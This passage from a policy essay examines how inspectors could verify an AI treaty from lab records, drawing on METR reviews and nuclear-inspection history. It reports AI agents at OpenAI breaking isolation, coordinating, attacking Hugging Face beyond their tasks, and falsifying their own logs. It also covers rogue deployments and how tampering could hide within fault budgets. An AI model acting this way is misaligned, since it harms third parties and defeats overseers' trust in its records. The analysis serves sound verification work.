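Inspectors can also reread old records with better tools. If a lab committed to its 2027 traffic in 2027, it can't rewrite that traffic when more capable software becomes available in 2029. Cankaya points out that a cheater would have to guess which tricks future software would miss. Rereading only works while the lab still has the transcripts. New tools will also raise new false alarms about old work, and the engineers who could explain it may have left by then.

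### Who would inspect

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international organization about 47% of the time. A deal between the United States and China would therefore probably begin with American and Chinese inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international body for a wider treaty, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

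Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits employment to seven years, which drives experienced people away. An inspector with whole-lab access would leave knowing several companies' research methods and would be a valuable hire for any of their competitors. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, in either direction. This would protect secrets but make the job even less attractive. An evaluation room helps because an inspector who sees only verdicts learns little that a competitor could use.

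Some inspectors could work at a lab permanently. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Cankaya suggests teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another, so that a government would have to corrupt several of them.

These measures still require trust. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware, the initial declarations and the rules for classifying work.

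### Challenges and refusals

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Inspections might also follow the chemical weapons treaty, under which a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection at short notice.

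States may hesitate to use such a right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to make formal challenges when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Drawing entries from a log at random has the same advantage, and the lab can't infer anything from being chosen.

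To keep inspectors from targeting a lab's most promising research, an agreement could limit how many records they may choose beyond those selected at random. It could also let a lab refuse to show a record to a person but still require the lab to put it in the evaluation room. A lab with a military contract or a customer's medical data could then protect that information and still be checked. Rules about records would not settle the political dispute over physical access to classified sites.

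### What present law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers write the summaries themselves and don't have to include a count of agents or a log of what the agents did.

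New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A lab could automate all its research without causing an incident it had to report. Neither law gives a foreign government access to a lab's records. IFP wants Congress to pass a transparency law on how companies manage the risks of automated research.

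Outside auditors may arrive sooner. American labs have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could gain useful practice in reading internal records, but a rival state would have no reason to accept the word of auditors hired by the labs.

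The European Union comes closest to giving a foreign body access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including American ones, and in some cases examine the models themselves. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026. An accompanying code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for checking how they manage serious risks, but as Gomez and colleagues explain, the results go to the company's board, and the code doesn't require an outside auditor. The Act exempts research on models before their release, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. A lab could argue that this covers an unreleased model used only to help build the next one.

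## What outside reviewers have learned from lab records

No foreign government has inspected an AI lab's records of its own model use. The closest equivalents are reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The companies took part voluntarily. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these reviews, though the companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A treaty inspector would have more legal power than METR, but its hosts would be much less willing to cooperate.

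### Four companies' internal agents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest of these reviews, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Each also supplied nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

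METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. If that is right, even an honest lab's log could be incomplete without the lab knowing. An inspector checking a limit would still need a count of what agents actually did, which METR's judgment about what was possible doesn't provide.

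METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its nonpublic information could appear in the public report. Unlike in some earlier METR evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them.

The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of their information. If a fifth company had joined and then quit after reading its private report, the public would never have known. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Treaty inspectors would need to disclose withdrawals, since a withdrawal would be the most important thing they could report.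 They would also need to compare labs, since each side would mainly want to know how the other's labs compared with its own.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the pace of automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it studied, which also includes forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast,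 Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
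|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

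Including the newest internal models raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, which Mowshowitz points out was still possible to argue from the released models alone. Through its access, METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which a usage log could easily record. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful dates in the assessment.

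METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, this means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

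All this came from a cooperative company over eleven weeks, with staff available to explain the numbers. If a treaty had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's range would have been consistent with both a lab that was complying and one progressing at twice the allowed rate.

### Why usage does not give the pace of progress

METR had Anthropic's usage data, but these didn't settle the question either. In October, staff said in informal polls on the company's chat system that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if the code is as good as before, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though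 some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how they might fit together. Cotra is also at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because they get more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to add 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while compute still adds 1, better methods have to add 3, triple what they added before. Cotra's range is two to three times.

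Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which the two matter about equally:

progress on methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling progress on methods takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra says, but it is close to the 12 that staff reported.

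A rival that saw a tenfold rise in research labor in a lab's log might therefore fear a tenfold rise in progress when the true rise was about twofold. Under the same formula, capping agents would reduce progress by a smaller proportion than it reduced labor. If a treaty halved the lab's total research labor, from nine times the old level to four and a half times, progress on methods would fall from 3 units to about 2.1. Total progress would fall from 4 to 3.1, or by less than a quarter.

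Inspectors could still use a log to enforce a limit on agent-hours, but they couldn't tell from it how much the limit was slowing anything down.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from the assessment. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted.

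Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Full publication would have let other experts try to interpret the evidence, but it might not have ended the argument. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

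Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports on its compute allocation, AI's share of research, and the oversight of agents. It also says there that it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If it does, they could take up the check that METR had to abandon.

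Anthropic's reason for redacting would apply much more strongly to a Chinese inspector. One compromise would let foreign inspectors see the evidence but report only their conclusion to their government. The government would then have to rely on their judgment of evidence it couldn't see, much as the public does with METR's report, though it might trust the inspectors more because it chose them. It would also want to know if any of them disagreed with the conclusion, since METR's own team wasn't unanimous.

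The computers in a secure evaluation room could establish whether an agent had changed a certain piece of training code, but they wouldn't help much in estimating the rate of progress. Experts made that estimate by weighing interviews, forecasts and test scores, and METR's staff disagreed after eleven weeks. The room releases an answer only if its three clusters agree, so it might never release one on this question.

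A lab's own government can also subpoena it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report.

### Checking a company's account against its data

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

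That matters because only 16 people took the survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so one answer was about 6% of the total. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Its more serious criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any major field supported it.

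None of the cryptography described earlier would have caught the miscounted answer, because the mistake was in the summary, not the survey data. This is another reason to spot-check a lab's monthly totals.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version of the August report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

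The public wording, "less than two", was literally true, but it didn't show how close the figure of 1.97 was to two, the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

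Any treaty with a numerical limit would similarly tempt labs to report only that they were under it. Inspectors should ask for the actual figure and its margin of error.

### Reading transcripts after an incident

The most detailed reading of agents' records followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report.

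The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Unlike token counts or scheduler records, this material also showed how the agents divided up the work and why some joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

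The records needed a lot of explaining, though. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators came back a second time, partly to clear up how OpenAI had assembled the data, and a third time because OpenAI was providing a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. Even then, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing, and they couldn't explain why many agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Until the third visit, they also mistook an agent's name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of a project. Foreign inspectors with a genuine transcript and nobody to ask could make the same kind of mistake and might base an accusation on it.

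The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run models, or around $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went on experiments. At that price, reading the daily sample of 72 sessions in the earlier example would cost about $22,000, but probably less in practice because these transcripts were unusually long.

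The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A log can therefore be false even if nobody at the company wants it to be. In October, METR urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security. Falsification by agents also strengthens the case for network taps.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident, and could redact any nonpublic information. The investigators quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would require more, including the ability to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior and search the training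 data for similar cases.

### What nobody has tested

None of these reviewers tried to find out whether a company had falsified its logs. Agents falsified the transcripts at OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied the data that exposed them. Two other exercises came somewhat closer. METR lists a three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, published in March 2026, and a similar one at OpenAI, published in October. In both, experts posed as a misbehaving agent and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Both tests rest on the assumption that the company wants its monitoring to work, and a company that wanted it to fail could turn it off for some agents.

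METR has never suggested that its reviews would withstand a developer trying to game them. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), relied on drafts and other materials that Anthropic chose to share, and METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't be robust against such a developer. A lab could help test whether reviewers can detect concealment by hiding a real project from a team of them and seeing whether they found it.

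The companies also had little to lose. A bad review might have embarrassed Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, but it wouldn't have taken away the company's chips or given a foreign government a reason to sabotage its data centers. A lab's candor under these conditions is weak evidence that it would be candid under a treaty. When Anthropic dropped the check of its computing power, METR could disclose this but couldn't make the company carry out the check.

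## Judging gaps and mismatches

When Anthropic dropped a planned check, METR could only report it. Treaty inspectors would also have to tell their government what such a gap meant. Nuclear and missile inspectors have faced this problem for decades, often with records that the inspected state wrote and stored.

### South Africa: records checked against uranium

South Africa accepted full IAEA inspections in September 1991 and declared its stock of uranium. To check whether the declaration was complete, inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants had made since the 1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they compared production records with electricity use, equipment downtime and transfers between sites, and analyzed many samples of the uranium. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but luckily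 it still had many from the mid-1970s.

The records could have been forgeries. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, inspectors recall taking samples of the records' paper to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which confirmed its age. One inspector recalculated fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator. He came to trust the records partly because the people who kept them had odd habits that would have been hard to fake.

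The amounts of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, still didn't balance. The plants had measured their depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth little. After making four more visits and examining many thousands of records, the inspectors explained most of the discrepancy at the plant that made bomb-grade uranium, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports.

By then South Africa's president had disclosed that the country had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. The inspectors had found no evidence that the uranium declaration was incomplete, and their later work supported this. But the declaration didn't show what the uranium had been for. In 1992 the inspectors had visited a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. Their hosts told them the air force used the building there as a storeroom and workshop.

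An AI lab's log could likewise be accurate about quantities but misleading about purpose. The case also supports keeping records for a long time and comparing them with electricity data. Hashes can show when records were made more reliably than ink dating can, provided that the lab sent the hashes at the time. Without such hashes, quirks in the records would be little proof that the records are genuine, since an AI model could now invent fifteen years of them, quirks included.

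The main difference is that inspectors could still measure the uranium. A chip that ran research agents last year looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Past computation leaves traces mostly in files, such as code, weights and transcripts, which the lab can edit or delete. Inspectors therefore need evidence recorded while the work was running.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

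North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. By July, sample results had begun to contradict this. Hans Blix, the director general of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste, but the analysis couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

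Blix also said that mistakes in such declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. The inspectors asked questions, took more samples and requested operating records. They asked informally to visit two sites they suspected of holding waste, and made a formal demand only in February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military. In March it announced it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

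The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the board based this finding on North Korea's refusal to give access. The board didn't need to prove how much plutonium the country had hidden. AI inspectors could use the same rule, since they too may be able to prove that a lab refused access but not what it was hiding.

North Korea's nuclear waste was much harder to hide than its plutonium. Blix estimated that each kilogram of plutonium produced about 200 cubic meters of waste, and satellite pictures had shown the suspected sites under construction. A secret project to improve a training algorithm may produce nothing larger than a few lines of code. The nearest equivalent to the North Korean samples is a network tap's record of the traffic, which exists only if somebody installed the tap beforehand.

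### Iran: recordings in the inspected state's hands

Iran ended many of its voluntary monitoring measures in February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept its cameras running but the recordings stayed in Iran. The agency hoped to use them later to reconstruct what it had missed. After an incident in June at a workshop that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed the four cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was in pieces and its storage medium was missing, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

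In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", the ability to keep track of material through regular oversight (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency will never recover this knowledge for Iran's production of centrifuges. Inspectors can't tell how many centrifuges Iran made without monitoring, beyond those they can see and count.

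Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed sites by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began.

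A lab that stores its own transcripts has the same control over the evidence as Iran had over the recordings, which is a strong reason to keep a backup with a neutral party.

A gap in an AI log may also be harder to repair than a gap in nuclear monitoring. Nuclear inspectors may one day weigh Iran's uranium and find hidden centrifuges. Inspectors at an AI lab would have to rely mostly on whatever files the lab chose to keep to learn what its agents did during a gap, while the lab would still have everything the agents discovered.

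### Missile tests and a factory gate

Missiles on test flights radio back telemetry, meaning measurements such as their acceleration. Under START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side had to give the other tapes of its telemetry and could encrypt very little of it. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) also required the sender to identify any gaps in the tapes and explain them where possible.

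The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* notes that the broadcasts helped the other side verify that the tapes were authentic. It also gives the original deadlines. The tapes were due within 50 days of the flight, the recipient had 45 days to complain that they were incomplete, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or supply new copies. Either side could take a remaining dispute to a joint commission. Later amendments extended the deadline for providing the tapes to 65 days and the deadline for responding to a complaint to 45.

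An AI agreement could adopt the duty to explain gaps, the deadlines and the commission, but the second recording would be harder to arrange. A rival can pick up a missile's broadcasts from far away, but an agent's traffic stays inside a building, so the rival would need taps there. It would also have to handle billions of requests a day instead of an occasional test flight.

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, stationed inspectors at factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

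Inspectors who lived near an AI lab would learn what normal activity looked like and could ask about an odd record the same morning, while the engineers still remembered it. Monitoring what physically enters and leaves the site would achieve much less, because a new algorithm can be moved electronically.

### Seventeen failures a day

Suppose one stored record in a billion stops matching its hash because of a disk error or a software bug. A lab that writes 17 billion records a day would then have 17 mismatches a day without any cheating. If inspectors treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed them all, the lab could pass off real tampering as a disk error.

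The number of failures that inspectors see depends on how they check. If they rehash every record, they find all 17. If they draw 10,700 records at random each day, they will see a failure of this kind about once every 256 years, so even one would be worth investigating. A test that reruns the model's work and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 107 accurate records in the same sample. Each kind of check therefore needs its own fault budget, an agreed number of failures that both sides treat as normal.

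The budget for rehashing has to be higher than 17, because chance alone makes the number vary. If faults are independent, the probability of exactly k failures in a day is

P(k) = e^(−17) × 17^k / k!

Adding up these probabilities shows that 30 or more failures would occur on about one day a year. The parties could therefore accept up to 29 failures a day and investigate when there are more. On an average day, a lab could hide 12 altered records without exceeding this limit. That is too few to rewrite the history of even one agent that made 1,000 requests, but it could be enough to hide a few false human approvals.

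Inspectors should therefore look at where failures occur as well as how many there are. Suppose one team writes 1% of the lab's records. If faults are random, three or more of the day's 17 failures will fall on that team about one time in 1,600. If the lab has a hundred such teams, one of them will have a cluster like this by chance about every 16 days. A cluster therefore justifies checking more records, but it is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

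Real faults aren't independent, since one failing disk can damage thousands of neighboring records. To help distinguish this from tampering, inspectors could draw more records from the same disk and more of the same team's records from other disks. If the damage affects every team that used the disk, the disk probably caused it. If it affects one team's records on several disks, somebody may have altered them.

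The parties could set the budget by running the whole system for a few months before the limits take effect. But the lab would have a reason to look unreliable during the trial, because more faults would give it a larger budget. To guard against this, the inspectors could run the same storage system themselves and compare fault rates. The budget should also shrink as engineers find and fix the causes.

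### From a failed check to a finding

Inspectors shouldn't need to read a secret transcript to learn that a disk failure caused a gap or mismatch in the log. Under stepwise disclosure, the lab reveals more only if a simpler explanation fails. The table gives one possible procedure, with invented deadlines.

| Step | What happens | What inspectors learn | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A second machine repeats the check using a backup copy | Whether the fault was temporary | 1 hour |
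| Explanation | The lab names a cause and supplies maintenance records | Which machine failed, and how | 1 day |
| Wider sample | The evaluation room checks related records | Whether failures follow the hardware or the work | 3 days |
| Joint investigation | Experts from both sides and a neutral country examine machines and question staff | What the work was for, if the records survive | 2 weeks |
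| Formal finding | A joint commission rules on the case | Whether it was a fault, a violation or unresolved | 1 month |

Most failures should be resolved at the retry or explanation stage, so few secrets would be at risk. The commission must be able to leave a case unresolved, because otherwise it would feel pressure to call an ambiguous fault innocent or criminal. But a lab could exploit this by producing one unresolved case after another, so several unresolved cases in the same team within a few months should lead directly to a joint investigation.

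### Lost records and refusals

The penalty for losing a record should be at least as severe as the penalty for whatever the record would have shown. If it is lighter, a guilty lab will still get rid of the record, even if losing it is a violation in itself.

This would be unfair if honest labs often lost records, but they can make such losses very rare. Suppose a lab keeps three copies of each record, and each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a quadrillion. Even with 6.2 trillion records from a year of logging, the lab would lose all three copies of a record only about once every 160 years. In practice, one bug might delete all three copies, so a neutral party that uses different software should hold at least one.

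A refusal is deliberate, so it shouldn't get a fault budget. If a lab rejects both a human reader and the evaluation room, the commission could find that the lab broke its duty to give access, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea. In its finding, the commission shouldn't claim that the lab was running forbidden agents, because a rival might act on the claim.

### When cheating is worth the risk

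In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell considered people who would cheat if they could get away with it but are afraid of exposure. They designed protocols that guarantee a chosen minimum chance of detection. This costs less than making cheating impossible, and it may be enough. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost to the cheater if that happens and G is the gain from cheating.

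Inspectors are more likely to catch cheating the longer it continues, because they need to detect it only once. If the records of 42 agents are false and inspectors draw 10,700 records a day from the lab's 17 billion, they have a 2.6% chance each day of detecting a false one. The chance rises to 31% over two weeks, and detection is almost certain over a year. These figures assume that the false records are in the log and that the check recognizes them.

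At 31%, the penalty has to be at least 3.2 times the gain. False accusations raise this further. If f is the chance that an honest lab suffers the same penalty by mistake, honesty also has an expected cost of f × C, so the condition becomes

(p − f) × C > G

If an honest lab has a 10% chance of being wrongly punished, the penalty has to be 4.8 times the gain from cheating to deter labs from doing it. If inspectors punished honest and dishonest labs equally often, no penalty would deter cheating.

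The argument is weakest when the gain from cheating is a decisive lead. A government that expects AI to bring military dominance may want that dominance more than it fears any sanction, and may expect that nobody could enforce a sanction once it is dominant. In that case, only detection before the lead becomes decisive counts toward p. A government that believes its rival is already cheating has still more reason to cheat, because it would be weighing the penalty against coming second.

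But a small secret team is unlikely to produce a decisive lead. Under a rough formula used by METR's Cotra, doubling overall progress takes about ten times as much research labor. In a lab that openly runs about a thousand agents, adding 42 increases the number by only 4%. A secret program with ten times as many as that 42 would face a 23% chance of detection each day. Deterrence should therefore work fairly well against a large program that needs months. It would be much less effective against a few agents that might happen to make a major breakthrough in two weeks, or against agents acting without anyone's permission, which may not care what happens to the country.

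Aumann and Lindell also distinguish a party caught cheating from one that stops responding, because an honest party's computer might crash. A treaty can't be that lenient, since a lab that expected to be exposed could stop responding on purpose.

### Slow audits and fast research

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, where "early" means before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. Arms-control procedures were seldom that quick. Under START's original deadlines, a dispute over a tape could take 125 days to reach the joint commission. If a lab's use of agents doubled every month, as it recently has at OpenAI, it would grow about 17-fold in that time. The North Korean case took about nine months from the first inconsistencies to the board's finding, long enough for a 500-fold increase at that rate.

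Even a few doublings in the number of agents a lab runs could make a finding obsolete, though no lab could keep doubling for long without running out of chips. The IAEA sets timeliness goals for how often its inspectors should verify nuclear material. It warns that the longer they can't do so, the greater the risk that it can't give assurance (IAEA, 2025). An AI agreement would need goals measured in hours for automated checks and days for human ones.

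Some steps can't go that fast, because people need time to question engineers and read transcripts. It would help if a lab that couldn't explain a serious mismatch by the deadline had to pause the agents and training jobs concerned until the investigation ended. Delay would then hurt the lab instead of the inspectors, so the lab would have a reason to cooperate. A rival could abuse this rule by challenging the lab's best projects, so the agreement should limit the number of pauses and require compensation when the lab turns out to be innocent.

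The rules would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have barely changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned substance.

### When a mismatch could justify action

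A mismatch can be weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Suppose 1 lab in 100 is cheating, and a check flags 95% of cheating labs and 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 labs, it would flag 95 of the 100 cheating labs and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so a flagged lab would have only a 16% chance of cheating. If a second, unrelated check of the same quality also flagged it, the chance would rise to 78%. But a second check adds little if the same software bug could have triggered both.

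A hawkish government may not wait for a second check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states already deter one another from seeking sole dominance through AI, because a rival could sabotage any such project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and perhaps to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think talks could help keep states from attacking ordinary consumer services.

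An ambiguous log could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous, because officials who already favored an attack could cite an unexplained failure with a specific date and location.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that states may miss a real breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one, and that the second error could lead to needless sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). No event as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack marks the moment when AI research becomes intolerable to a rival.

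Wasil and colleagues left open how to match the response to the violation. One reasonable scale would be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Failures within the fault budget | Repair and routine monitoring |
| Unresolved mismatch | More samples and a temporary pause in the work concerned |
| Lost record | Agreed penalty and an outside backup |
| Refusal of access | Formal finding of breach, a pause and limits on new chips |
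| Confirmed violation that has stopped | Penalty, resident inspectors and closer checks |
| Confirmed large violation that continues | Joint sanctions, a halt to chip supplies and a demand to shut the work down |

The table leaves out sabotage and military force because no log could justify them by itself. A state considering either would need independent evidence, such as tap records and a witness, that forbidden work was continuing on a large scale. It should also have given the lab a chance to answer, and have good reason to think that an attack would stop the work. A log is especially weak evidence of that, because the lab may already have copied its discoveries elsewhere.

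An attack could also end the inspections. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A state that bombed a rival's data center over a suspicious log might destroy the records that could have shown whether the suspicion was right. The rival would then have little reason to let inspectors into its other data centers.
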